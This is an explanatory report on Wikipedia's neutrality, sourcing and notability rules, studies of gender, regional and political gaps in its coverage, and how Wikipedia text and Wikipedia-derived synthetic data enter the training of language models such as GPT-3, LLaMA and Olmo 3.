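# What language models inherit from Wikipedia's norms, and what happens when models write the encyclopedia

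## What do Wikipedia's rules ask for, and what could a language model inherit from them?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. It exists in more than 300 languages, and its articles get over 15 billion views a month, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a guide for researchers written mostly by staff of the Wikimedia Foundation. The Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, leaves nearly all editorial decisions to the volunteers, who have written their own rules on what an article may contain and how it should read.

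Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that, for most commercial models, includes Wikipedia. Wikipedia's volunteers wrote their rules for an encyclopedia, but those rules may also have shaped how chatbots answer questions.

### Neutrality and due weight

English Wikipedia's editors wrote their first policy, the neutral point of view (NPOV), in February 2001, according to the editor Risker's *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (2026). It requires articles to represent the significant views that reliable sources have published "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Editors cannot agree to set this policy aside.

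Johnson and colleagues divide NPOV into tone and due weight. To keep a neutral tone, editors should not state an opinion as a fact ("so-and-so is the greatest") or a fact as an opinion. "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" breaks the rule because it makes a settled matter look open. Editors also avoid loaded verbs. "Said" is safer than "claimed", which suggests that the speaker may be lying.

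Due weight means that each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, not among the public or Wikipedia's editors. A belief that millions of people hold may get a line or nothing if no serious publication defends it. For example, the article on the Earth does not discuss modern belief in a flat Earth, which has its own article.

NPOV doesn't require an article to find a midpoint between opposing views or to avoid criticism. If the reliable sources on a ruler mostly call him a dictator, a neutral article can too. Johnson and colleagues describe NPOV as calling for impartial summaries rather than impartial content, and they warn researchers that a faithful summary may be quite positive or quite negative.

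About 126 language editions have a written NPOV policy. In June 2026 a working group that included Risker proposed a short common standard for the smaller Wikipedias, many of which had only a link to the long English policy. The group opened a discussion due to run until 15 July. English Wikipedia would comply without changes. Most research concerns the English rules, and this report focuses on them too.

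### Which sources count

Fairness between sources means little until somebody decides which sources count. The other content rules, in their wording of spring 2024, make that choice.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check an article's statements against a reliable published source. Even if editors are certain that something is true, they may not add it until such a source has published it. Whoever adds material must show that it is verifiable, and other editors may delete uncited material that is open to challenge. The policy once summarized this as "verifiability, not truth", a phrase that now appears in a footnote. Some editors never liked its implication, and the Wikipedia essay *Verifiability, and truth*, which has no official force, argues that content must also fit the known facts. Surprising claims, such as those that contradict the prevailing view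 in their field, need several high-quality sources.

Wikipedia's no original research policy bars editors from assembling well-sourced facts into arguments of their own, which verifiability alone would allow. If one source states A and another states B, an editor may not join them to suggest C unless a reliable source has already drawn that conclusion about the subject. The policy's example is a sentence that sets the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace beside the 160 wars since its founding. Joining the two halves with "but" implies that the UN has failed, while "and" with "only 160 wars" implies that it has done rather well. Under the same policy, editors should prefer secondary sources, which analyse events at some distance, to primary ones such as diaries or eyewitness accounts, and they may not use their personal experience at all.

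Wikipedia judges a source's reliability mostly by whether it checks facts, publishes corrections and has an editor who can refuse a piece. Academic journals, university presses and mainstream newspapers rank high. Personal websites, self-published books and social media posts rank low, with exceptions for recognised experts and for people describing themselves. Bias does not disqualify a source. McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, gives the example of one source that is glad unicorns aren't real and another that wishes they were. Both can be reliable, but a source that reports that unicorns are real is less reliable than either.

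Editors argue about some outlets so often that they keep a summary of the results, Wikipedia's perennial sources list. Its ratings run from "generally reliable" down to "deprecated", which editors first applied to the *Daily Mail* in 2017. Ratings can also vary within an outlet. Editors trust *Forbes* articles by staff but not by outside contributors, and they trust CNET articles only from before October 2020. The list carries a notice that "context matters tremendously" and that it only summarises past discussions. McGrady defends Wikipedia on most points but thinks the list has cut short debates that editors should have case by case. One study that Johnson and colleagues cite found that only 23% of English articles used any source on the list.

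Wikipedia's notability guideline covers whether a subject gets an article. The subject usually needs significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of it. A book-length history of IBM counts towards an article on IBM, but a newspaper's passing remark that Bill Clinton played in a school jazz band called Three Blind Mice is not enough for an article on the band. The guideline describes Wikipedia as a "lagging indicator" because a subject has to receive attention elsewhere before it gets an article. Due weight and the other content rules, not notability, determine what goes inside an article.

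Together, the rules let editors who will never agree on what is true argue productively about which sources to use and how to summarise them. McGrady sees this shift as something that helps make possible an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit stands until someone disputes it. The editors then discuss it on the article's talk page, and if they get stuck they can ask outsiders to join through a noticeboard or a formal request for comment. The quality of an argument, judged against policy, is supposed to matter more than the number of people making it. Administrators can block a disruptive editor but do not rule on content. When editors can't agree on a change, the old text usually stays.

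This can take years. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, cite an earlier study which found that 39 facts in the article on "clean coal technology" went through 142 rewrites over three years.

### One sentence under the rules

An invented case shows the rules at work. A woman who grew up beside a river adds this to an article about the local dam:

> The disastrous Hesk Dam wiped out the valley's salmon, and everyone who lives there knows the company hid it.

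An editor would cut "disastrous" first, because NPOV forbids giving a verdict in the encyclopedia's own voice. The word could come back later as the opinion of a named critic.

The second half of the sentence fails verifiability. It accuses an existing company of a cover-up and offers no source, so another editor should delete it at once, without leaving a "citation needed" tag and waiting. The woman replies that she saw the dead fish herself. That doesn't help her, because the ban on original research covers personal experience. What remains is this:

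> The Hesk Dam wiped out the valley's salmon.

This needs a source too, so she goes looking. She finds fisheries statistics showing that catches fell by 60 percent between 1990 and 2000, and a history of the dam that gives its opening date. She writes:

> After the Hesk Dam opened in 1991, salmon catches fell by 60 percent.

Each half of the sentence now has a good source, but neither source connects the dam to the fish, and the sentence plainly implies a connection. This is the same problem as in the UN example. She needs a published source in which someone else draws that conclusion.

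Eventually she finds three journal articles that blame the dam for most of the fall, and a newspaper report in which the dam's operator blames overfishing. A helpful colleague suggests "Some people blame the dam, while others blame overfishing." Due weight rules that out, since it puts one interested company level with the published research. They end up with this:

> Salmon catches in the Hesk valley fell by 60 percent between 1990 and 2000. Fisheries studies attribute most of the fall to the Hesk Dam, which opened in 1991. The dam's operator attributes it to overfishing.

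The first sentence states the figure without attribution, because no source disputes it and "according to the statistics" would make a fact sound like an opinion. The passage attributes claims about the cause of the fall to named parties, because reliable sources report a disagreement about it. An editor could still object that three studies are enough to state the cause as fact, or that the operator's view deserves no space. The written rules don't settle these objections, so editors have to do so on the talk page.

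The finished text attributes each conclusion to its source and never states in Wikipedia's own voice that the dam killed the salmon. The woman's testimony no longer appears, and it can return only if a journalist or historian interviews her and publishes the result.

### What a model could take from the articles

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in a huge collection of text, while the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in a fitting style, but it is not yet a dependable assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one by training it on example requests with good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then training it to favor answers that human or automated judges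 prefer (preference optimization). Wikipedia comes in mainly during pretraining, so users would notice what the model learned from it only if that learning lasts through post-training.

A language model could learn Wikipedia's norm of neutrality even though nothing in pretraining mentions it. If thousands of articles attribute contested judgements to named parties, a model gets better at predicting articles by learning where such attributions belong. It might not learn the reasoning behind the wording, though. Ashkinaze and colleagues quote the scholar Joseph Reagle, who wrote that Wikipedians understand neutrality less as an end result than as a process, and an article on its own is an end result.

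A model could inherit three different things from such text, and they can come apart.

Coverage, meaning which subjects appear at all, follows from Wikipedia's notability rule. A chatbot that inherited this pattern would describe the Hesk Dam fully and accurately, but be vague or invent details about a smaller weir upstream that locals care about just as much and no newspaper ever covered. Wikipedia's influence is hard to isolate, however, because any subject with an article should by definition have coverage elsewhere, and the model has probably learned from that coverage too.

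Framing is how the text describes a subject. If a user asks whether the dam killed the salmon, and the chatbot answers that most studies blame the dam while the operator disagrees, it is attributing each view to its source, as the rewritten sentence did. A chatbot that answered this way across many subjects would have a disposition, a stable tendency in how it answers. Here too, the cause might not be Wikipedia. Careful newspapers attribute opinions in the same way, and a developer can train an assistant not to take sides without thinking of Wikipedia.

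Wikipedia also has rules about what counts as support for a claim. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father watched the salmon die below the dam. An answer that treats this as an anecdote and refers her to published studies would follow Wikipedia's ranking of sources, though scientists are also trained to distrust single anecdotes. The ban on original research would be a more distinctive thing to inherit, because scientists don't share it, but here the resemblance looks weak. Chatbots often combine facts into new conclusions, which Wikipedia editors may not do in articles, so models can't have inherited all of Wikipedia's rules.

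### Is neutrality itself a value?

Wikipedia's rules do not favour one view over another among those that reliable sources hold. They do take a value position on kinds of knowledge, because they favour published knowledge over unpublished knowledge and institutions with editors and reviewers over eyewitnesses.

The woman from the valley loses out on both counts, and so does any community that keeps its history by telling it. "Published" is a fairly generous word on Wikipedia, to be fair. It covers documents in public archives and even the inscription on a tombstone, and sources may be in any language, although the English edition prefers English ones when the quality is equal. But a story that lives only in people's memories has no way in until someone writes it down and makes it public. Johnson and colleagues point out that Wikipedia can cover only what reliable sources have already documented,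 so it also takes on the choices that news organisations make about which stories deserve reporting. Some language communities have very few sources of their own to draw on. (How far such gaps and slants show up in measurements is a separate, empirical matter.)

Other critics think the rules protect established opinion. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, quotes his neutrality policy of January 2002, which said an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". He compares this with the present wording, which refers to proportion. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *What happened to Wikipedia’s neutrality?* (2026), dates the change to August 2005, when editors began to discourage "undue weight" for discredited ideas, and argues that this made Wikipedia the voice of the establishment.

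Sanger makes the more careful version of the complaint in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*. He separates a substantive question (did Israel commit genocide in Gaza?) from an editorial one (how should the article describe the views on whether it did?). He argues that editors can reach consensus only on editorial questions, but that in practice the person who closes a discussion often decides the substantive one, and the article then states the chosen view as fact. His examples are the articles on the Gaza genocide and on the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. Some working editors share his unease about the process. In reply to Risker's proposal, the editor ToBeFree wrote that there is no neutral point of view and that consensus-building often becomes a vote.

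Sanger's distinction is useful, but editors who apply it still have to make the kind of judgement he objects to. Before they can describe the views on a question, they must decide which views are significant and whether the question is still open. Treating the shape of the Earth as settled is a substantive decision, and an encyclopedia that refused to make any would have to qualify every fact with "scientists believe". His examples do show that "seriously contested" has no precise boundary, and that the editors who join a discussion decide where to draw it.

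Both complaints are about using prominence in published sources to decide what deserves space, but the proposed replacements are quite different. One is to count how many people hold a view, which would do little for a small community's oral history, and the other is to admit first-hand testimony, which would give a popular theory no more support than it has now.

The defence of the rule is mainly practical. People who disagree about the dam can usually agree on what a journal printed, which gives them something checkable to argue over. The research that Johnson and colleagues review is encouraging, though I would not rely on it too heavily. It finds that articles become more moderate in tone as edits accumulate, and that groups of editors with mixed politics debate more constructively and produce better articles, on science as well as on politics.

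Part of the evidence comes from a survey that 118 of 500 editors answered. Good articles may also attract a mixed group of editors, as well as result from one.

The rule also keeps out fringe claims. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so its volunteers need a basis for refusing someone who is certain he has found a cure for cancer. Even without medical training, they can refuse the claim because no reliable source has published it. Jimmy Wales, the other co-founder, wrote that a view held by only a tiny minority does not belong in Wikipedia, whether or not it is true and whether or not its holder can prove it. Wikipedia will therefore leave out some correct claims until they are more widely accepted.

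The defence that the rules keep out quack cures applies as well to a chatbot's answers as to articles. The defence that they give co-authors common ground applies less well, because a chatbot has no co-authors, and its answers have no talk page where the woman from the valley could make her case.

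## Whose views and subjects do those rules favour in practice?

Wikipedia can favour some subjects and views even though its written rules apply equally to a physicist, a village and a senator. Volunteers choose which articles to write, and they can use only what somebody else has published.

### Who edits

The Wikimedia Foundation surveys active editors every two years. In its 2024 *Community Insights* survey, 80% of respondents identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025). Respondents could choose more than one answer. Wiki Education, a non-profit that brings university classes into editing, reports that 16–18% of editors in the United States are women. The Foundation sent out its next survey on 16 April 2026, but the project page, *Community Insights 2026*, has no results yet.

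Such surveys probably undercount women. Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw checked an earlier one against a representative poll of Americans. Women were 49% of Wikipedia's American readers in the poll, but only 40% of the American readers who answered the Wikipedia survey. Assuming that women who edit were as reluctant to answer as women who read, Hill and Shaw raised the estimated share of women from 17.8% to 22.7% among American editors and from 12.7% to 16.1% among all editors, still far below half.

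Editors are also well educated. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights/2018 Report/Contributors* (2018), 85% of contributors had gone beyond secondary school, and the most active had slightly more education than the rest. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites earlier work that describes editors as mostly Western, young, white and male.

None of this proves that the articles lean the same way. Johnson and colleagues point out that the political topics an editor works on are only a weak guide to that editor's politics. However, men and women do differ in what they read about. In a study of readers quoted in The Signpost (2024), the volunteers' newspaper, men read more about sport, games and mathematics, women read more about broadcasting, medicine and entertainment, and each read relatively more biographies of their own sex. If editors choose subjects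 the way readers do, a mostly male group will leave out more women without intending to.

### Women's biographies

About one biography in five on English Wikipedia is about a woman. Huq and Ciampaglia (2024), in *Survival of the Notable*, collected 1,975,779 biographies, including many that editors had since deleted, and found that 390,962 (19.8%) were about women. Earlier counts they review put the share between 17% and 23% in several other large editions, such as the French, Arabic and Russian.

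Women's share of biographies depends heavily on when the subjects lived. It is only 5% to 10% for people born around the 17th and 18th centuries, and about 25% for people alive today. Huq and Ciampaglia also repeat an estimate that women account for half of the biographies of living people once athletes are left out. That estimate looks rough, because it fits with the 25% only if athletes make up at least half of all biographies of living people. Still, sport probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

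Claudia Wagner and colleagues found that many language editions of Wikipedia cover prominent women well, but that women's biographies differ from men's in their topics, wording and links. Women's pages tend to link to men's, for example. Huq and Ciampaglia similarly found that when editors decide not to keep a biography as a separate article, they merge a woman's into a man's more often than the reverse.

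Deletion has attracted the most research. Any editor can nominate an article, volunteers then discuss for about a week whether its subject is notable, and an administrator closes the discussion. Francesca Tripodi examined 22,174 biographies nominated between 2017 and 2020 and found that editors nominated women's biographies disproportionately often. In April 2017, women's biographies were 17% of those on the site but 41% of those nominated for deletion. Women's biographies were also kept more often than men's, which suggests that editors nominate them on weaker grounds. The higher survival rate may also be due to Women in Red, a volunteer project that writes women's biographies and defends them in deletion discussions.

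Tripodi's data did not show how old the articles were when somebody nominated them. A new article is usually short and thinly sourced, so an early nomination catches it at its weakest. Huq and Ciampaglia therefore used survival analysis, a method from medicine that follows each case until an event happens or the study ends. The chance that a biography is still free of nomination at time *t* is a running product:

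S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of biographies that have reached a given age without a nomination, and dᵢ is the number that editors nominate at that age. If 1,000 biographies reach their thirtieth day and editors nominate ten of them that day, the running figure shrinks by 1%. Biographies that nobody nominates still count for as long as the researchers observed them.

Huq and Ciampaglia found that, from Wikipedia's start to November 2023, editors nominated women's biographies for deletion sooner after creation than men's. Editors then took longer to agree to delete the women's biographies, even after the researchers controlled for the size of the discussion. Huq and Ciampaglia had expected those decisions to be faster. This pattern fits Tripodi's view that editors are too quick to question women's notability.

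Another study, by Worku and colleagues, found no systematic bias in deletion decisions between articles of interest to men and those of interest to women. Johnson and colleagues therefore call the evidence on deletion mixed. The findings may be compatible, though, because Worku's team studied editors' decisions, not which articles they nominated for deletion.

Deletion can't explain most of the gap, because most of the missing women never had an article. Huq and Ciampaglia's data contain 84,366 biographies nominated for deletion, about 4% of the total. Their figure of 19.8% already includes women whose articles editors deleted after such discussions.

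### Editors, sources and the world

A skew like this can begin with the editors, who choose what to write and what to challenge. It can begin with the sources, if journalists and scholars have written less about some people than others. Or it can begin earlier, if fewer women had the chance to do the things that people write about.

In 2018 Donna Strickland became the first woman in 55 years to win the Nobel Prize in Physics. She had no Wikipedia article at the time, although the two men who shared the prize had been in the encyclopedia since 2005. Somebody had written a draft about her, but it never went live because she did not count as notable.

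Part of the explanation is physics itself, which had gone 55 years without a female laureate. Another part may be a lack of press coverage, which mattered because Strickland's own papers were not independent of her and so could not establish her notability. The editors who rejected the draft may also have played a part. Gérard Mourou won for the same work and had an article. Either journalists had written more about him or editors had been readier to find what they wrote, and we can't tell which from the missing article alone.

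Suppose that a field contains 100 men and 100 women of equal accomplishment, and that journalists have published full profiles of 40 of the men and 20 of the women. An unprejudiced editor who applies the notability guideline will accept 40 men and 20 women, and an audit will find every decision correct. Women will then make up half of the field but only a third of its Wikipedia biographies, entirely because of the difference in press coverage.

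Suppose volunteers then write articles about 30 of those 40 men but only 10 of the 20 women. The women's share drops from a third to a quarter. This second loss comes from the editors, and they could repair it under the existing rules.

Measuring the editors' part is hard because it requires comparing people with equal coverage in reliable sources. Wagner and colleagues instead counted the language editions with an article on a person and the Google results for the person's name. By those measures, the women on Wikipedia were on average more notable than the men, which could mean that they had faced a higher bar. But Huq and Ciampaglia object that the number of search results doesn't show how many reliable sources cover a person. Women's biographies are also more likely to be about living people, who presumably leave more traces online.

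Lemieux and colleagues studied how Wikipedia editors apply the label "too soon" to academics, which they use when they think somebody doesn't yet have enough independent coverage. Women with high search-engine coverage were more likely to lose their articles for this reason, but men with high coverage were not. That difference is hard to explain by press coverage, though search coverage is again a rough stand-in for what editors are supposed to check.

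Reagle and Rhue compared Wikipedia with Britannica, whose paid editors worked from the same history and much the same literature. Wikipedia covered far more people, but the articles it lacked were more likely to be about women. So history and the available literature can't fully explain Wikipedia's gender gap in coverage.

Women's share of biographies rises when editors work to raise it, which is the best evidence that editors' choices matter. Since Women in Red started in 2015, the share on the English Wikipedia has risen from about 15% to 19%, though subjects must still be notable. On the Welsh Wikipedia, most biographies are about women, according to The Signpost. This is possible partly because a small edition covers only a fraction of the people who would qualify, so its editors have more freedom to choose whom to include.

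### Poorer regions

The same mechanism works against places with few publishers. Researchers have repeatedly found gaps in Wikipedia's coverage of the Global South, and the news that Wikipedia's editors cite comes from a handful of rich countries. Yang and Colavizza (2024), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, report a 2008 count of the most-cited news outlets, in which the BBC came first, far ahead of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Of the top twenty, four were British, four were Australian and nearly all the rest were American. Those outlets cover a flood in Chad only if a foreign editor considers it important enough.

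Johnson and colleagues suggest comparing coverage of culturally specific subjects across language editions. If the Swahili Wikipedia has a long article on a Kenyan town, based on Kenyan newspapers, and the English one has two sentences, the sources exist and English-language editors have not used them. If both articles are short, the sources may be missing, or the Swahili edition may have too few volunteers. Editions differ greatly in both the sources available and the number of volunteers.

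### Political slant

Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu made the first large measurement of Wikipedia's political slant in 2012. They scored 28,382 articles on US politics with an index built from phrases that one party's members of Congress use more than the other's. Democrats favour "estate tax" and "Iraq war", for example, while Republicans favour "death tax" and "war on terror" (Rozado, 2024, *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*). The articles used the Democratic phrases more often. This lean shrank over the site's first ten years, mainly because newer articles balanced the older ones, which changed little.

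The index has limits. Johnson and colleagues note that 60% of the articles contained none of its phrases. "Estate tax" is also the legal name of the tax, so a neutral encyclopedia would probably use it regardless of what Democrats called it. Greenstein and Zhu later compared about 4,000 articles with their counterparts in Britannica and found that Wikipedia's less-revised articles leaned further towards the Democrats. Johnson and colleagues attribute the differences between the two encyclopedias mostly to the length and range of Wikipedia's articles, not their tone.

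In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado measured sentiment instead of vocabulary. He took 1,628 terms from existing lists, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and news organisations, and collected the Wikipedia paragraphs that mention them. The language model GPT-3.5 then labelled a random sample of those paragraphs as positive, neutral or negative towards the person or organisation named.

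Rozado found that Wikipedia articles were more negative about right-leaning American presidents, members of Congress, governors and Supreme Court justices than about left-leaning ones. The same was true for journalists, news organisations and Western prime ministers. He calls the tendency mild to moderate. He found a negligible difference for British MPs and no real one for US think tanks.

Rozado's method can't establish his conclusion that Wikipedia is failing to meet its own neutrality policy, because the policy requires articles to match their sources and he did not compare the two. Suppose a court convicts one senator of bribery while another retires with honours. Articles that report this faithfully will get different sentiment scores, and an editor who evened them out would be breaking the policy. Johnson and colleagues add that sentiment analysis usually fails to distinguish a neutral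 account of somebody's death from a loaded account of something harmless. They recommend it only for closely matched comparisons, such as between an article's wording and that of the sources it cites.

Rozado answers one objection, that right-wing figures may themselves say more negative things, which articles then quote. He told the model to label how the text treated the person and to ignore the tone of the person's own remarks. His results could still reflect scandals, or newspapers that treat one side more harshly.

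The result for British MPs counts against the simplest version of Rozado's conclusion, that editors dislike the right in general, because Conservative MPs did not come out worse. Rozado suggests that British politics is less polarised, and that other people who share MPs' names may have distorted the data. Editors, newspapers and politicians all differ between the two countries, so the comparison doesn't show which of the three produced the American gap.

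Yang and Colavizza measured the political leaning of the news outlets that Wikipedia cites. They started with 29.3 million citations in English Wikipedia as of May 2020 and scored each outlet by the average politics of its Facebook followers, from −2 for very liberal to 2 for very conservative. An outlet whose followers were 20% very liberal, 40% liberal, 30% moderate and 10% conservative would score −0.7. The average citation scored −0.51, which they call a moderate liberal lean.

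Yang and Colavizza tested whether reliable outlets happen to have liberal readers, which would be one defence of the editors. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets on accuracy. Outlets with the middling grade of "mostly factual" had a baseline score of −0.56, where negative scores are liberal. Those with mixed reliability were 0.20 more liberal, and those with the highest grade were 0.16 less liberal. Every grade stayed on the liberal side, and accuracy had no steady relationship with politics. The whole model, which also included article topics, explained less than 5% of the variation.

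Johnson and colleagues caution that only 16.6% of the citations received a political score, and only 10.4% also had a reliability grade. The 16.6% is less of a limitation than it sounds, because most of Wikipedia's citations are not to news. Yang and Colavizza estimate that 8.9 million are, so the 4.9 million with political scores could cover up to about half of the news citations.

The study's lack of a baseline is a bigger problem. We don't know the average score of all the reliable news that editors could have cited. If it is also about −0.5, editors have reproduced the lean of the press they had, but if it is −0.2, they have added a lean of their own. Johnson and colleagues insist on separating news organisations' choices about what to cover from editors' choices among the resulting coverage, because the remedies are entirely different.

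Citing a liberal source doesn't necessarily make a sentence liberal either. The score is for the whole outlet, and editors may take only a date or a vote count from an article. Partisan news in America also relies largely on attacking the other party, and Wikipedia's editors are quick to tone down attacks on politicians.

In a 2015 experiment, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow added positive and negative facts, all with reliable sources, to the Wikipedia biographies of US senators. Editors removed the negative facts more often and sooner. Since Kalla and Aronow supplied both the facts and the sources, the difference had to come from the editors. None of the observational studies isolates editors' behaviour as cleanly. The bias favoured sitting senators of either party and did not appear for senators who had recently retired or died.

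The newest study's results are broadly similar. Vlahos and colleagues at Ghent University had four language models rate the neutrality of Wikipedia's articles on 1,394 government ministers and officials from around the world, from −2 (strongly biased against) to 2 (strongly biased in favour). The models judged about 30% of the articles biased, more often in the subject's favour than against. Ratings were slightly higher for politicians whose parties support equality for LGBT people, by 0.08 points for each one-standard-deviation increase in that support. The increase for parties open to immigration was about half as large. A party's left-right position on economics made no significant difference.

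This contradicts Rozado less than it seems to. American parties divide on social and economic questions together, so a small preference for social liberals would show up there as a preference for the left. But the ratings are not very reliable. The models disagreed widely, with Claude rating only 35% of the Wikipedia articles neutral and DeepSeek 90%, and nobody has checked the ratings against human readers' judgements. The models were also given only the article itself, which is enough to judge tone but hardly enough to judge due weight.

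There is decent evidence of a mild liberal lean in the sources Wikipedia cites and in how warmly some political articles describe their subjects, but much less evidence that editors introduced it.

### What a change of rules could fix

If editors could not nominate a new biography for deletion in its first few weeks, they would have time to add sources to articles about women before anyone judged them. That would address the pattern that Huq and Ciampaglia found, but not the much larger number of articles that nobody has written, where more volunteers would help more than new rules.

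Whether Wikipedia should change which sources count is harder to judge. Yang and Colavizza suggest that it could widen its sourcing policy to include cultures that pass on knowledge orally. A community with no press of its own might then get an article it otherwise wouldn't have, but readers would find the claims harder to check.

Looser sourcing standards might do little to raise women's share of biographies. Suppose editors in the invented field above began to accept university newsletters, which profiled another 20 men and 10 women. Both groups would gain articles, but women would still be a third of the total. Their share would rise only if the newly accepted sources profiled proportionally more women than newspapers did. Changing the rules also can't make up for profiles that were never written or careers that women were refused.

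Political slant is a different case, because NPOV is meant to make articles follow their sources. A rule that required equal warmth towards both parties would make editors depart from the sources whenever those were warmer towards one party. But how editors interpret the existing rule also affects what articles say. Sverrir Steinsson found that a changed reading of Wikipedia's policies, together with the departure of editors sympathetic to fringe ideas, made articles reject pseudoscience and conspiracy theories more firmly, and also gave the site a reputation for leaning liberal in American politics. Editors could return to the earlier reading and perhaps lose some of that reputation, but the fringe claims would return too.

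## How do Wikipedia's text and standards enter training data?

Developers put Wikipedia's articles directly into training data. They also train on web pages and machine-written exercises derived from those articles, and some have used Wikipedia as a standard for deciding which other web pages to keep. This filtering once affected far more training text than Wikipedia's own articles contain.

### The articles themselves

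*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) documents an early case, OpenAI's GPT-3, in detail. OpenAI collected about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which English Wikipedia made up 3 billion, or 0.6%. It sampled more often from sources it considered better, so Wikipedia supplied 3% of the text that GPT-3 trained on. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web pages.

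Meta gave Wikipedia a little more weight in LLaMA. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA* that Wikipedia made up 4.5% of the training data and that training made 2.45 passes over it. They used copies from mid-2022 in 20 languages.

The best recent evidence comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes all the training data for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied 2.51 billion of 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, or 0.04%. The team had 3.69 billion such tokens available, so pretraining used the equivalent of about two-thirds of them.

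| Model | Wikipedia's share | Passes | Wikipedia tokens in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3% | 3.4 | about 10 billion |
| LLaMA (2023), largest versions | 4.5% | 2.45 | about 63 billion |
| Olmo 3 (2025), including Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.7 | 2.5 billion |

(The token counts for GPT-3 and LLaMA follow from the other published figures. LLaMA's is high partly because it covers 20 languages, while Olmo 3 uses only the English and Simple English editions.)

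Wikipedia's share of training data fell mainly because developers now train on far more web text, while the encyclopedia grows slowly. But Ettinger and colleagues also chose to train Olmo 3 on fewer Wikipedia tokens than GPT-3 was trained on. They repeated their code about three times and their mathematical web pages more than four times. To set the proportions, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured each on a set of test questions, and chose the mixture they predicted would do best. Wikipedia apparently didn't help enough to be worth repeating. They also thought small, valuable sources have little effect in pretraining and are better saved for a later stage.

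*DataComp-LM* (2024), which compares training sets by training the same model on each, supports the same conclusion. It replaced a third of a web collection with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and forum answers. This raised scores by 1.4 to 2.2 points for models trained on loosely filtered web text, but lowered the score by 1.2 points when the web text was already well filtered. All these sources were added together, so the result doesn't show Wikipedia's separate effect.

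Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, although its web pages run to the end of 2024. Later edits to Wikipedia can reach the model only through other websites. The copies used for training are also incomplete. Touvron and colleagues removed hyperlinks from LLaMA's articles, and Ettinger and colleagues removed the formatting code. Training text from the article about the invented Hesk Dam would still include the claim that "fisheries studies attribute most of the fall" to the dam, but probably not the citation that lets readers verify it.

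Outsiders can't fill in a row of the table for closed models, because the developers don't publish their training data. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) complain in *AboutMe* that commercially prominent models often lack the documentation that such work needs.

One indirect way to estimate Wikipedia's share of a model's training data is to examine the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers build it before training the model by repeatedly joining the pair of symbols that occurs most often in a sample of text, so the order of the joins contains information about the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used that order to estimate that Wikipedia made up 6.7% of the text behind LLaMA's tokenizer, fairly close to the 4.5% that Meta reported for the model. For books, however, the estimate was 23.1% against a reported 4.5%, so a tokenizer's sample can differ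 a lot from the model's training data. Companies also borrow tokenizers, as Meta did when it built Llama 3's by extending the one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. This method can't show whether Wikipedia's share in the newest closed models is closer to LLaMA's 4.5% or to Olmo 3's 0.04%.

### Copies, paraphrases and exercises

Wikipedia's 0.04% share of Olmo 3's training mix includes only the text that the developers took from Wikipedia's own files. Another 76% of the mix came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, which can also contain Wikipedia text because many websites copy it, as its licence allows.

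Ettinger and colleagues first deleted identical documents, which cut the web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Among near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers, they kept only the most recently collected one. Finally, they removed long passages that recurred across documents, always leaving at least one copy of each. If fifty websites had copied the Hesk Dam article word for word, about one copy should have survived, possibly alongside the official one.

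Rewritten copies are harder to catch. A travel site that retells the article in its own words shares too little wording with the original for the software to match them. The site will still describe the Hesk Dam rather than the smaller weir upstream, which has no article to retell, but it may well say that the dam killed the salmon without mentioning the studies or the operator. Paraphrase probably preserves Wikipedia's choice of subjects better than its framing. Ettinger and colleagues don't count either kind of copy, so Wikipedia's real share is above 0.04% by an unknown amount.

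Developers now produce paraphrases themselves by having one model write training text for another. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through midtraining, a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens selected to improve particular skills. Three billion of those tokens came from Wiki-to-RCQA, for which the team had Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, write reading-comprehension questions and answers from Wikipedia passages. Olmo 3 therefore trained on more text generated from Wikipedia than copied from it. The generated text made up 3% of midtraining, about 70 times Wikipedia's share of pretraining. It also came later in training, when models memorise most strongly, according to research that Ettinger and colleagues cite.

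*It's All Training* (2026) describes how the French company PleIAs built the dataset SYNTH by generating almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, fewer than 1% of those in the English edition. One model writes questions about each passage, and another writes answers and the reasoning behind them. This process is repeated 100 times for each passage, with variations in the kind of question, the imagined user and the language.

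Wikipedia's editors largely determined SYNTH's coverage. Most of its articles come from the "vital articles" list, on which volunteers rank 50,000 subjects by importance. A subject needs much more than notability to get onto this list. PleIAs used every section of the top 10,000 articles but only the introductions of the rest, and added articles on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps. A model trained only on SYNTH will have any gaps that remain, because it sees no other web text that could fill them.

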